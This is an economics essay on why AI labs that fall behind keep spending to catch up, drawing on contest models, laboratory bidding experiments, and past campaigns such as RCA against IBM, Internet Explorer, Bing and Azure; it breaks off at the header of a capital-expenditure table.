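Customers will switch to a trailing lab that produces a better model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. A frontier model loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rivals take four fifths of what it loses. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Fast turnover makes it easier for a trailing lab to take the lead, but it also makes the lead less valuable.

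### More than one prize

If the runner-up earns 0.25, its effort to catch up falls from 0.68 to 0.52 because it has less to gain from drawing level. But its research costs only 0.14, so it makes a profit while trailing and has no reason to leave. Income for second place can explain why labs stay in the race, but not why they spend more after falling behind.

Prizes for single rounds are better at keeping a trailing side fighting. If every round of the best-of-three contest also carries a prize of 0.5, the trailing side spends 0.22 after the first round and the leader spends 0.28, a ratio of 7 to 9 instead of 1 to 3. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, prove a similar result for long races without luck. When each round carries a prize, even a large lead never fully discourages the other player, and in most positions the two fight only over that round's prize. Konrad and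 Kovenock suggest that in research, such a prize could be knowledge that makes a firm's other products cheaper. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014), in *Keep On Fighting*, study a series of contests in which a win today gives an advantage tomorrow, and find that the trailing side's expected effort exceeds its rival's at some stage.

AI development seems to offer several prizes. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. Some strengths and weaknesses persisted, with 29 of 104 developer-category pairs staying above or below expectation in every quarter. On OpenRouter, the number of developers with a substantial share of use, weighted by size, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

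Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Where a developer trailed the best rival by 10 more points, its next release improved by 4.8 more points on average. Raman and colleagues checked that measurement noise alone doesn't explain this. But the pattern doesn't show that trailing developers spent more, because cheap copying would also produce it.

### Assets that keep their value

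A patent race that costs $10 billion a year for a $100 billion prize breaks even at a 10 percent yearly chance of success. If a firm can resell half of what it buys, it breaks even at 5 percent, but the leader gets the same discount. When both firms recover half of their costs in the one-step model, both efforts rise by about 45 percent, and the trailing firm still makes about three quarters of the level firm's effort.

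If a firm can recover part of its spending only after losing, that discount favors the trailing firm. Suppose each firm buys $10 billion of machines, which the winner uses itself and the loser can rent out for a total of $5 billion. A leader with a 20 percent chance of losing expects to recover $1 billion, while a follower with an 80 percent chance expects to recover $4 billion. The follower therefore has a lower expected net cost for the same machines.

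What the money buys then matters, because different assets lose value at different rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model's share of revenue falls by 96 percent in a year, while the capability that a developer carries into its next models loses roughly 40 to 50 percent. Companies write off their servers over five or six years. A lab that loses the race is left with an almost worthless model, some useful knowledge and its servers.

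Chips have kept their value unusually well during the present memory shortage. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that a new buyer of Nvidia's GB300-class machines in 2026 faces 3.2 times the cost of a company running older H100 chips it has already paid for. Owners therefore keep old chips in service longer. The shortage makes chips a more expensive but safer purchase for a trailing lab. But the old chips hold down the price of computing in the mass market, which limits what a losing lab could charge for its new ones.

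### Access to money

Every change so far gives the firm a new reason to spend. A relaxed budget constraint, meaning access to money for a project that doesn't pay for itself, only lets the firm spend what it already wanted to, so it makes no difference unless the firm was short of money. A start-up that falls behind, for example, may lose customers and investors just when it needs cash, which a rich parent company can provide.

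Money can also change incentives when the people who control it have no better use for it. A division that will lose whatever it doesn't spend has no reason to save any of its budget, however poor its chances. But a firm that gets money easily may make less effort. In an earlier version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues predicted that pressure from debt may lead firms to innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and they found support for this in British patent data.

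Even the richest companies have limited budgets. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. The companies have to borrow at unprecedented levels or redirect free cash flow to pay for it. If access to money alone explained the spending, a rise in interest rates should end it at both leading and trailing labs.

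### Founders, confidence and sunk costs

A founder who controls a company may want things that its other shareholders don't, such as prestige, influence and the pleasure of winning. Economists call these private benefits. Aghion and colleagues discuss an older model by Oliver Hart in which managers care less about profit than about keeping the firm alive and themselves in their jobs. Stronger competition can make such managers work harder.

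The effect depends on what the founder wants. If the founder values not being behind at 0.5 per unit of time, a trailing firm's effort is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a level firm. This is mathematically identical to a losing penalty of 0.5, so spending alone isn't enough to tell whether a company is protecting its profits or its founder's pride. If the founder values only being first, a level firm gains most of the extra motivation, and its effort rises to 1.32 while a trailing firm's rises only to 0.76. A founder's desire to be first is therefore a weaker explanation for catch-up spending than a dislike of being behind.

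Overconfidence can make a trailing firm spend more when it is far from winning and less when it is close. Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Overconfidence and Strategic Behavior in Elimination Contests*, find that an overconfident player makes less effort than a rational rival in the final but can make more in the semifinal. The best-of-three contest shows why. Suppose the trailing side wrongly believes that its effort counts double. At one win each, it would spend 0.23 against its rival's 0.25, because it would think less effort was enough. But it also overestimates the value of reaching one win each, at 0.42 instead of 0.25, so it spends 0.10 in the second round rather than 0.05, though still less than the leader.

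Escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing project because of what it has already cost, can lead a trailing lab to spend more whatever it believes about its chances of winning. In each of the models above, past spending doesn't affect the next decision. A lab with this habit would spend more after an expensive failure than after a cheap one, even with the same gap to close.

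### Predictions that differ

All of these explanations are consistent with a trailing lab spending more, and several may apply to one company, but their other predictions differ. If the reason is cheaper catch-up, for instance, labs should spend more on staff and data as well as chips. If it is salvage value, the extra spending should come more from labs that own their machines than from labs that rent.

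| Explanation | Incentive or ability | Who escalates | When they stop | How they pay, and what they do with the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing penalty | Incentive | Companies whose older business an AI rival could damage | When that business is safe, or beyond saving | From the threatened business's profits; the machines serve its products |
| Cheaper catch-up | Incentive | Labs well behind that can hire the leader's staff and use its methods | Near the frontier, where little is left to copy | With smaller budgets than the leader's; much of the money goes to staff and data |
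| Overtaking in one move | Incentive | Labs with a new approach, even from far behind | When the new generation arrives and they have missed it | In bursts around new methods; they abandon old models quickly |
| Several prizes | Incentive | Labs with a strength in one field | When that field stops paying | From sales in that field; they build narrower models |
| Salvage value | Incentive | Labs that own chips and data centers | When rental and resale prices fall | With loans secured on the machines; they rent out or sell what they can't use |
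| Relaxed budget constraint | Ability | Labs with rich parents or eager investors, leaders included | When money becomes scarce, whatever the gap | With subsidies, new shares or debt; no particular use of the assets |
| Founder's private benefits | Incentive, for the founder | Companies whose founder can overrule other shareholders | When the founder loses control or interest | Over shareholders' objections; they keep machines for their own models even if renting them out would earn more |
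| Overconfidence | Perceived incentive | Labs whose leaders repeatedly forecast success too early | After enough missed forecasts, or near the top | With commitments based on those forecasts; they plan little for other uses |
| Escalation of commitment | Perceived incentive | Labs that have already spent the most | When new managers take over | By adding money to failing projects; they are slow to sell or write off assets |

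## Tests in the laboratory and in other industries

Experiments can test these predictions on real people. The researcher sets the prize and the cost of effort, and the same people play while ahead, behind and level. The players are usually students competing for a few dollars, with no older business to protect, so their choices can't show how much a large company would spend. Real competitions have serious stakes, but the researcher has to work out who was behind and why they spent what they did.

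In laboratory experiments, trailing players usually spend less than leaders, as most of the models predict. But they spend far more than the models predict, sometimes so much that they would have earned more by quitting.

### Best-of-three contests

Mago and colleagues had 108 students at Chapman University each play 20 best-of-three contests, with a new random opponent for each contest. In the simplest version, the overall winner got 100 experimental francs, worth four US dollars.

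In theory, a player who loses the first round cuts their bid from 16.4 francs to 4.7. In the experiment, the losers didn't cut back. First-round bids averaged 22.2 francs, and the losers then bid an average of 23.5, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. The losers probably raised their bids by more than these averages suggest, because higher bidders win more often, so the losers' own first-round bids were probably below average.

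Trailing players lost money on average by continuing to bid. They drew level in 39 percent of contests, and the last round was then worth about 18 francs to each player (half the 100-franc prize minus the average bid of 32). A trailing player therefore paid 23.5 francs for an expected return of about 7, and would have been about 17 francs better off quitting. The two players together bid about 122 francs per contest, more than the prize was worth.

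In another version of the contest, Mago and colleagues tested whether losing a round also damages morale. They gave luck a larger role and added a prize of 25 francs for each round won, choosing the numbers so that both players had equal reason to bid in the second round. If losing damaged morale, the trailing players would still have bid less. They bid 23.3 francs and the leaders 24.4, a difference small enough to be chance. So when trailing players bid less than leaders in the other versions, they were probably responding to the incentives. This is some support for applying the models to companies, which may not have morale in the same sense.

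In theory, adding a 25-franc prize for each round, with luck at its normal level, raises the trailing player's bid from 33 to 60 percent of the leader's. In the experiment, both players bid more when these prizes were added, but the ratio fell from 82 to 76 percent. Trailing players showed little discouragement even without the prizes, so this is weak evidence against the idea that several prizes keep a trailing firm in the race. It does suggest that discouragement, the problem the extra prizes are meant to solve, is smaller than the theory implies.

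### The wish to beat a rival

Mago and colleagues mention that some players may care about doing better than their opponent rather than about money. They don't solve the three-round contest for such players, but one can still work backward from the last round.

Suppose each player maximizes their own winnings minus the opponent's, and the prize is 1. The winner of the last round finishes 1 ahead on prize money and the loser 1 behind, so each has 2 at stake and spends 1/2, twice as much as a player who only wants money. The two are evenly matched, so reaching the last round is worth 0 to both. One round earlier, a win moves the leader from 0 to 1 and the trailing player from −1 to 0. Both have 1 at stake and spend 1/4, so trailing doesn't discourage a player with this motive at all.

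The table gives the bids in francs for the version without round prizes.

| | If players want money | If players want to beat the opponent | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 16.4 | 25 | 22.2 |
| Round 2, leader | 14.1 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Round 2, trailing player | 4.7 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Round 3 | 25 | 50 | 32.5 |
| Chance that the contest ends after two rounds | 75% | 50% | 61% |

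The results lie between the two predictions in every row except the leader's, and the trailing player's bid is much closer to the second prediction. The fit is worse in the version with more luck, where players bid 22 to 24 francs in the first two rounds. The predicted bids were 7.5 francs based on the money motive and 15 based on the wish to beat the opponent.

An earlier experiment by Roman Sheremeta, which Mago and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence that people will pay to win. About half of the participants spent money to win a contest whose prize was zero. If students will do this against an anonymous opponent, a founder might plausibly do it against a famous one, but an experiment with students can't show how strong that motive is when the spending runs to billions.

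Mistakes must explain part of the overspending. They bias the results most for trailing players, because a player whose best bid is close to zero can only err by bidding too much, so a confused player who is behind will look determined. Bids fell with practice but were still well above the predictions in the last five of the 20 contests.

Spending differed far more between individual players than between leaders and trailing players. In the version without round prizes, players' average spending per contest ranged from 11.3 to 127.9 francs, while trailing players bid only 18 percent less than leaders. Players who avoided risk in a separate lottery task tended to spend less, except in the version with more luck.

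Some people do drop out, perhaps because of a lasting handicap. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* describes an experiment by Müller and Schotter (2010) in which participants with low ability tended to make no effort, while those with high ability made more than the theory predicts. Mago and colleagues' players were equally able and differed only in who had won the last round. A firm that is behind because one project failed may therefore behave quite differently from one that is worse at research, even if their products are equally far behind the leader's.

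### Races with many stages

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race in an experiment. Participants had limited budgets, and the first to win ten rounds won the race. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the predicted way. A widening gap also didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly for the leader. Tied players did invest more near the end, as predicted, but people generally invested more the further they had progressed, so being tied may not have been the reason.

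A newer experiment gives the theory more support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 participants run 470 races based on the work of Fudenberg and colleagues. The first player to collect 16 points won 20 units of money. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each got another free, to represent knowledge spreading between firms doing research.

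Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a head start of two or four points. The long races started from zero, and in the short races the player with fewer points started with eight. The table compares the average number of points players bought per round with the theory's predictions.

| Position | Predicted | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
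| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The predictions for leaders and followers apply when the gap is at least two points, but the averages also include rounds with a gap of one.

Followers made about half as much effort as players who were level, which fits the prediction that falling behind discourages people. But they gave up far less readily than predicted. Leaders responded by working harder than they would need to under the theory, and players who started ahead won or shared the prize about 95 percent of the time.

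Practice made followers less persistent in the long races. Players who began the session with long races bought 1.10 points per round when they were behind, while those who had already run five short races bought 0.59. In the short races, experience made almost no difference (0.97 and 0.95).

The cost of fighting on may explain this. If a follower and a leader both buy two points every round in a short race, the follower spends 1.6 units before the leader finishes, so an 8 percent chance of winning the 20 units would be enough to break even. In a long race, the follower spends 3.2 to 4 units and needs a 16 to 20 percent chance. Starting leaders won 95 percent of the time, so fighting on was a mistake in both kinds of race, but it was more expensive in the long ones, where people seem to have learned to avoid it.

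Most companies don't get this practice. The managers of a trailing AI lab are probably in their first race of this kind, so the behavior of beginners may better predict what they will do.

Kassab and Xie also estimate that a follower bought about 1.4 points in the round after knowledge had spread, compared with about 0.4 otherwise. This fits the argument that a trailing firm tries harder when catching up costs less, since a player here gets the free point only by doing some research. But knowledge spreads only if both players invested in the previous round, so the estimate also selects for followers who hadn't given up. Some of the difference must come from persistent players who would have kept investing anyway.

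Two other experiments, which Kassab and Xie summarize, are closer to an industry in which the race doesn't end with one winner. Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz (2018) tested the step-by-step model. When they made competition fiercer, players who were tied invested more in research and trailing players invested less, as the model predicts. For AI labs, the obvious example of fiercer competition would be a price war among the leaders.

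Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) ran races that could continue indefinitely and awarded several prizes along the way. Their participants responded less to changes in costs and prizes than fully rational players would. A model in which people usually choose the better option but make some mistakes matched both the direction and the size of the results well. A race model may therefore be useful for predicting whether a firm will increase or reduce its effort, but be badly wrong about the size of the change.

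### Penalties for losing

Gelder and Kovenock (2017), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, tested the theory that trailing players will make a last stand instead of giving up if losing carries a penalty. Two players fought a series of battles in which the higher bid always won, and the first to win four took the prize. In some contests, the loser also paid a penalty.

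Both behaviors appeared among players who were losing, and how often they appeared depended on how much the penalty mattered. The evidence was mixed when Gelder and Kovenock pooled everyone's bids, but clearer for individual players, who tended to follow one of several recognizable strategies.

The most common strategy, however, was escalation, in which bids rise. This makes it hard to infer the cause of rising spending. A search company that spends more after falling behind in AI may be responding to the threat to its advertising business, but many people in a laboratory raise their bids even when the theory doesn't predict it. It would be better evidence if companies with more to lose escalated more than those with less to lose, because Gelder and Kovenock varied the size of the penalty.

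### Money already spent

Escalation of commitment, in which players keep bidding to justify their earlier bids, is hard to detect from spending alone. Mago and colleagues found that players who had spent more in the first two rounds also bid more in the third. Escalation could explain this pattern, but so could some players liking to bid and bidding high in every round.

*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports an experiment with a two-stage contest in which players learned something about their position after the first stage. In theory, a larger head start lowers both players' bids in the second stage, and money spent in the first doesn't affect them. In the experiment, players who had spent more in the first stage also bid more in the second. This effect was stronger among players who were behind, and for leaders it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

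A wish to recover past spending can explain that difference, since leaders expect to recover their money anyway. A general taste for high bids can't easily explain it, because leaders presumably have that taste too. This is some laboratory evidence that trailing firms spend more just to recover what they have already spent, but it is limited because the players answered to nobody. A manager who has defended an expensive project to a board also has a reputation at stake, which could weaken or strengthen the effect, depending on whether the board punishes failure or a change of mind.

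The same experiment casts doubt on the most extreme theoretical result, that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out. Small head starts raised bids in the second stage, and only larger ones lowered them, by less than predicted. In Zizzo's experiment, followers also kept pace with the leaders unless they were far behind. How these results apply to an AI lab that trails by a few months depends on whether that counts as a small gap, which laboratory experiments can't settle.

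### Races with real stakes

Sports offer many contests in which the score shows who is behind. Mago and colleagues compare their results with a study of best-of-three tennis matches by Malueg and Yates (2010). In matches between equally skilled players, Malueg and Yates found that the winner of the first set was more likely to win the second, as expected from the incentives, and they found no sign of an extra boost from confidence. This agrees with the laboratory results on why trailing players do worse. The study can't confirm that trailing players overspend, because nobody can measure a tennis player's effort, and Malueg and Yates had to infer it from who won.

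Companies leave better records of what they spend, but their position in a race is harder to establish. Mago and colleagues, citing Zizzo, described the field evidence on patent races as inconclusive. One difficulty is that a firm that falls behind usually differs from the leader in other ways, such as size, staff or luck with earlier projects. Any of these could also change its research budget.

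A study listed on the website of the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group on innovation policy, identified real patent races and analyzed them with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Here, it compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Such firms should be similar in most other respects, so any later difference between them probably results from who won the race. The study found that races were common, especially in information technology. Winners did significantly more follow-on innovation than losers, and their later work stayed closer to the subject of the patent.

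The patent itself may explain much of the difference between this result and the experiments, in which people who fell slightly behind kept spending. A patent gives the winner a legal right to build on the invention and makes the same work less profitable for the loser. The loser may then do more research elsewhere without doing less overall. The study also compares losers with winners, so the gap between them could come entirely from winners doing more.

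The laboratory players, by contrast, could still win the whole prize when they chose to keep spending. A trailing AI lab is more like them than like a firm that has lost a patent. When a rival releases a better model, the lab still has the right to train its own, and its next release can put it ahead.

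## Earlier catch-up campaigns by technology companies

Company histories show how firms behave in races that last years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In each of the six campaigns compared here, a firm with profits from another business tried to catch a much stronger rival. RCA challenged IBM in large computers. Microsoft challenged Netscape in web browsers, Google in search, Apple and Google in phones, and Amazon in cloud computing. Google built the social network Google+ to compete with Facebook.

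These cases deliberately include both successes and failures and are not a random sample. They can't show how often trailing firms quit, because a firm that gives up at once leaves no campaign to write about. Statistical studies of patent races are a better guide to that. The cases are more useful for learning what kept a campaign going and what ended it.

### RCA against IBM

RCA, which made televisions and owned the broadcaster NBC, had sold a few computers in the 1950s. In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers for business and science) that could all run the same programs. Within about three weeks, RCA decided to build machines that would run System/360 programs with little or no change and give 15 to 20 percent more performance for the money. According to *Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980), an exhibit in the government's antitrust case against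 IBM, some at RCA objected that its own customers could then move to IBM as easily as IBM's could move to RCA. RCA went ahead because IBM had far more customers who might switch.

The plan worked for a while. RCA's computing revenue in the United States rose from about $89 million in 1965 to $211 million in 1969. But many of its machines needed maintenance every day, while some of IBM's could run for weeks without any. According to Sobel's *RCA* (1986), IBM had about 70 percent of the mainframe market, and RCA was in fifth place in 1969.

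RCA responded by spending more. Robert Sarnoff, who became chief executive in 1968, hired managers from Ford and IBM and set out to make RCA the second-largest computer company. By 1969 RCA had committed more than $570 million to computers, almost half of it in the previous three years.

In June 1970 IBM announced its next generation of computers, System/370. RCA's new generation was late, so it released machines that were mostly its old ones with new memory and lower prices. Customers renting the old machines returned them and rented new ones that did much the same work for about 15 percent less. RCA also had high manufacturing costs, which an internal review put at 42 percent of revenue, compared with 14 or 15 percent at IBM.

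In July 1971 RCA's president, Anthony Conrad, assured the computer division's marketing managers that RCA had no plans to sell the business. Two months later he and three other executives, none of whom had worked in the division, met for an hour and a half and decided to leave the computer business. The board agreed the next day. Management estimated that the division would need another $702 million by 1976, an average of more per year than RCA's 1970 net profit of $91 million. The division's finance chief thought the estimate was at least $100 million too high.

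Conrad later testified that RCA could have raised the money and would eventually have made a profit, but that other projects offered profits sooner and with less risk. If so, RCA could afford to continue but left because further spending wasn't worth it, as happens in race models. But Donald Petrie, a director and investment banker, had told Sarnoff that RCA couldn't raise even half a billion dollars. *Historical Narrative The 1960s* and Sobel both put much of the blame on RCA's management. Blaming management suited IBM in the antitrust case, but Sobel had no such interest.

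RCA recovered little of the money it put into computers. It had lost about $241 million before tax on them since 1958, and it set aside another $490 million to cover the cost of leaving the business, an amount it later reduced to $412 million. Sperry Rand, another computer maker, bought the business for about $137 million and took in about $370 million in revenue from RCA's customers over the next three years.

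### Browsers and cloud computing

Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995, when most people used Netscape's Navigator browser. In early 1996 Navigator had more than 70 percent of browser use and Internet Explorer about 5 percent. By late summer 1998 each had about half. These figures come from the court's findings of fact in the antitrust case against Microsoft, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) published. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer, and its team grew from five or six programmers in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999.

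Microsoft's spending improved Internet Explorer until, by late 1996, the average user couldn't see a significant difference between it and Navigator. The court found that quality alone would have raised Microsoft's share far less and far more slowly than it rose. Microsoft also gave the browser away with Windows, stopped computer makers from removing it, and rewarded internet providers for favoring it. An appeals court later upheld the ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

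Microsoft earned little from its browser but was using it to protect Windows, which customers needed because most programs ran only on it. If developers started writing programs for Navigator instead, customers could do without Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted Paul Maritz, a Microsoft executive, who warned in April 1995 that Netscape could take revenue that would otherwise go to Windows and Microsoft's applications. The court concluded that Microsoft's heavy spending on distribution was profitable only because it protected Windows. Microsoft therefore had a large losing penalty, which it could avoid by catching up.

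Microsoft opened its cloud computing service, Azure, in 2010, four years after Amazon Web Services. Both rent out computing power and storage over the internet. The first version of Azure couldn't run ordinary Windows Server software. In IT Brew's *How Azure rose to the ranks as a cloud giant* (2025), Microsoft's Mark Russinovich recalls that companies wanted to move their existing software to the cloud and couldn't use Azure for it. Microsoft later made this possible.

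*Shocker! Amazon remains the top dog in cloud by far* (Darrow, 2015) reported a Gartner estimate that Amazon was still supplying more than ten times as much computing power as the next 14 providers combined. Ten years later Amazon had 29 percent of the market and Microsoft 22 percent, according to *Microsoft Azure Closes Cloud Gap with AWS* (Tech Newsday, 2025). Computing power and market share are different measures, so the gap may have closed less than these figures suggest. But Azure was growing faster. In early 2017 its revenue was rising by 93 percent a year and Amazon's cloud revenue by almost 43 percent (Fortune, 2017). At those rates, the ratio of Amazon's cloud revenue to Azure's would halve in a little over two years.

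Unlike Amazon, Microsoft already sold software to many large companies. Gartner, quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Slowly Gaining on Amazon Web Services* (2014), judged that Microsoft aimed to make its cloud work smoothly with the software customers ran on their own machines. Microsoft also promised to keep its prices comparable with Amazon's.

Microsoft's revenue from cloud products for businesses, including Office, had more than doubled year on year in six straight quarters by the end of 2014, according to *Despite Microsoft's Wicked Acceleration, AWS Sets a Mean Pace on Cloud* (Bekker, 2015). Some people credit Satya Nadella with this growth. The run began before he became chief executive in February 2014, but he had previously led the cloud division.

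### Search, phones and social networking

Microsoft built its own search engine in 2005 and has run it as Bing since 2009. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Bing had about 6 percent.

Microsoft's online division lost $12.36 billion between early 2006 and 2013, according to Business Insider's *One Last Look At The Giant Money Pit*. CBS News reported that it lost $2.56 billion on revenue of $2.53 billion in the year to June 2011. Microsoft also wrote off $6.2 billion in 2012, mostly on aQuantive, an advertising company it bought in 2007 (Microsoft, 2012). The $12.36 billion can't include this write-off, because the division's losses for the last four years alone would then exceed the total. The losses and the write-off together come to about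 $18.6 billion, although the division ran the MSN website and an advertising business as well as search.

Nadella gave a much larger figure in court, saying that Microsoft had put more than $100 billion into search since 2009 (Barakat and Liedtke, 2024, *Court rules Google's search engine dominance is antitrust violation and illegal*). That is presumably spending before subtracting revenue, and it averages about $7 billion a year. In 2021 alone, Google paid more than $26 billion to phone makers, browser companies and others, mainly to make its search engine the default. Google, the leader, was outspending Microsoft, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts, but Microsoft continued to compete.

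Bing made progress for a time. Microsoft's *Online Services Division Performance* put Bing's share of American searches at 17.9 percent in 2013, up 2.3 percentage points in a year. That figure probably left out phones, where Google had almost 95 percent of searches by 2020. Apple and Google controlled most phones, so Microsoft's failure to build a popular phone probably hurt Bing too.

Windows Phone's share of new smartphones fell from 3.4 percent in mid-2013 to 2.5 percent a year later, according to The New York Times' *For Microsoft, Cloud Business Looks More Promising Than Mobile* (2014). In September 2013, weeks after chief executive Steve Ballmer said he would step down, Microsoft announced that it would buy Nokia's phone business. The purchase closed in April 2014, after Satya Nadella had succeeded Ballmer. CIO's *Microsoft writes off $7.6B, admits failure of Nokia acquisition* put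 the final price at about $7.9 billion. Microsoft (2015) announced in July 2015 that it would write off about $7.6 billion, nearly the whole price, and cut up to 7,800 jobs.

Developers prefer to write apps for phones that many people own, and people prefer phones with many apps. A similar cycle had protected Windows from Netscape, but in the phone market it probably worked against Microsoft.

Google had similar trouble with Google+, which it launched in 2011, when Facebook already had several hundred million users. Fortune (2014), citing a book about Google, described the network as a company-wide effort to catch up. One source gave Google+ 300 million monthly users in 2015, compared with 1.4 billion for Facebook, but other estimates for Google+ were as low as 4 million to 6 million (Fortune, 2015). Google could promote its network to everyone who used Gmail or YouTube, but it couldn't make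 their friends switch from Facebook. It closed the consumer version in April 2019, mainly because few people used it (Segarra, 2019, *Google+ Will Officially Shut Down on April 2*).

### The six campaigns compared

| Campaign | Gap near the start | Spending or losses | Length | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA in mainframes | IBM had about 70% of the market; RCA was fifth in 1969 | $241 million in losses, plus $412 million set aside to leave | 14 years, the last seven with IBM-compatible machines | Sold in 1971 | Unreliable and dated machines; better uses for the money |
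| Microsoft in browsers | Netscape above 70%, Microsoft about 5% (early 1996) | More than $100 million a year on development | About three years to draw level | Microsoft caught up and took the lead | Equal quality; free distribution with Windows |
| Microsoft in search | Google had 80% of US searches (2009) | About $18.6 billion in losses and write-offs by 2013 | Since 2005 | Still a distant second | Google's default placements and larger supply of user data |
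| Microsoft in phones | 3.4% of new smartphones (mid-2013) | About $7.9 billion for Nokia's phone business | Nearly five years to the write-off | Written off in 2015 | Too few users, and probably too few apps; a new chief executive |
| Google+ | Facebook had several hundred million users (2011) | Not published | Nearly eight years | Closed to consumers in 2019 | Users' friends were on Facebook |
| Microsoft Azure | Amazon supplied over ten times the computing of the next 14 firms combined (2015) | Not reported separately | Since 2010 | Close second, 22% to 29% (early 2025) | Existing corporate customers; a better product |

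Microsoft, Google and RCA had enough money to sustain their catch-up campaigns for years, but they eventually ended them. Microsoft and Google could have afforded to continue. In the quarter when Microsoft wrote off the phone business, it would have made an operating profit of $6.4 billion without the write-off and related charges, according to eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft’s Q4 Earnings* (2015). Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, so losing to Facebook hardly damaged its main business. RCA was less secure, but it still found money for other projects, including more than $250 million for its communications business between 1972 and 1976.

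All three companies eventually gave up, as the discouragement prediction implies, but much later than in the simplest patent race, where the trailing firm exits immediately. RCA left 15 months after IBM announced its new generation of computers, and seven years after deciding to match the previous one. Microsoft wrote off its phone business about a year after its share had fallen to 2.5 percent. The head of Google+ left in April 2014, amid speculation that the network was finished, and Google announced its closure four and a half years later.

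The cost of continuing may explain some of the difference. RCA needed hundreds of millions of dollars for new machines, while Google could probably keep a little-used website running cheaply. Three cases are too few to be sure, but if this explanation is right, trailing AI labs should have to decide sooner than Google did whether to continue, because each new generation of models requires another large investment.

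A new chief executive can start a campaign as well as end one. Sarnoff expanded RCA's computer business after taking over and later recommended selling it. Nadella wrote off a purchase that his predecessor had arranged, which fits the idea that managers find it easier to abandon projects they didn't start. Yet he kept funding search, where Microsoft had also lost billions before he took over. Bing was in second place but still brought in almost $12 billion in 2022.

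In both successful campaigns, Microsoft had an asset that the leader lacked, but the companies behind the failed campaigns had such assets too. Netscape had no operating system on which to install its browser, and Amazon had no comparable range of business software. Similarly, Microsoft could promote Bing through Windows, and Google could promote Google+ through its other services. An asset seems to help only if it changes what customers choose. Windows gave Microsoft's browser to people who had no strong reason to prefer another, while promotion could not give Google+ users the friends they had on Facebook. This pattern is weaker evidence because it is easy to pick out the decisive asset once the winner is known.

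The losing penalty explains some of these cases but not others. RCA had no older business that IBM's computers threatened, and it left the computer market. Microsoft was protecting Windows against Netscape and its server software against Amazon, and it persisted in both cases. But phones also threatened Windows, and Microsoft gave up on them. By 2015 it may have concluded that spending more on phones would no longer prevent the damage to Windows.

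### How far the comparison carries to AI

Customers probably find it easier to switch AI models than to leave Facebook or replace a phone and all its apps, as the fast turnover on OpenRouter suggests. The closest parallel among the six cases is RCA's plan to make computers that could run IBM's programs, which made it easier for customers to switch to RCA and also to leave it. People who use the same chatbot every day may be less likely to switch, as may companies that have built products around one model. Google's payments to be the default search engine show how much a leader may spend to preserve such habits.

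AI model generations are also much shorter than mainframe generations were. Six years passed between IBM's System/360 and System/370, so a competitor that wasn't ready for the change could be stuck with outdated machines for years. In AI, a lab rarely leads for more than a few months. A lab that fails with one model can try again soon, which makes it more reasonable to keep competing than it was for RCA.

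A trailing AI lab's equipment should also have a higher salvage value than RCA's did. RCA's computers lost value once it wanted to leave the computer business, because customers feared that nobody would service them. An Nvidia AI chip works as well for a new owner, and any lab can train its models on it. Prices could still collapse if several labs tried to sell or rent out their chips at once.

Trailing AI companies are spending far more relative to their size than RCA would have. The $702 million that RCA declined to spend would have been about 4 percent of its revenue each year. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than half of its revenue, although not all of that was for catching up in AI. Because RCA's directors rejected a much smaller burden, their decision is weak evidence of when a company like Meta would stop.

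A new technology can also reopen a race that the leader seemed to have won. In September 2025 the judge in the search case banned Google's exclusive distribution agreements but let the company keep Chrome and continue paying for placement. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the rise of AI as one of the biggest factors in the case. According to MLex, the judge wrote that "GenAI changed the course of this case". Chatbots gave people another way to look things up, and within three years of ChatGPT's release they had become a more serious threat to Google's search engine than Bing had been after 16 years and $100 billion.

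## What AI firms' accounts show about spending and funding

If AI firms spent more because they were behind, their budgets should have grown faster than the leaders' over the same years. Company accounts allow a rough test. The two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing, so the test has to use spending by Microsoft and Amazon, the cloud companies that host much of their work.

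The table shows capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars, from company reports and forecasts. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026, so the table includes SpaceX only for 2026.

| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Position at the frontier |
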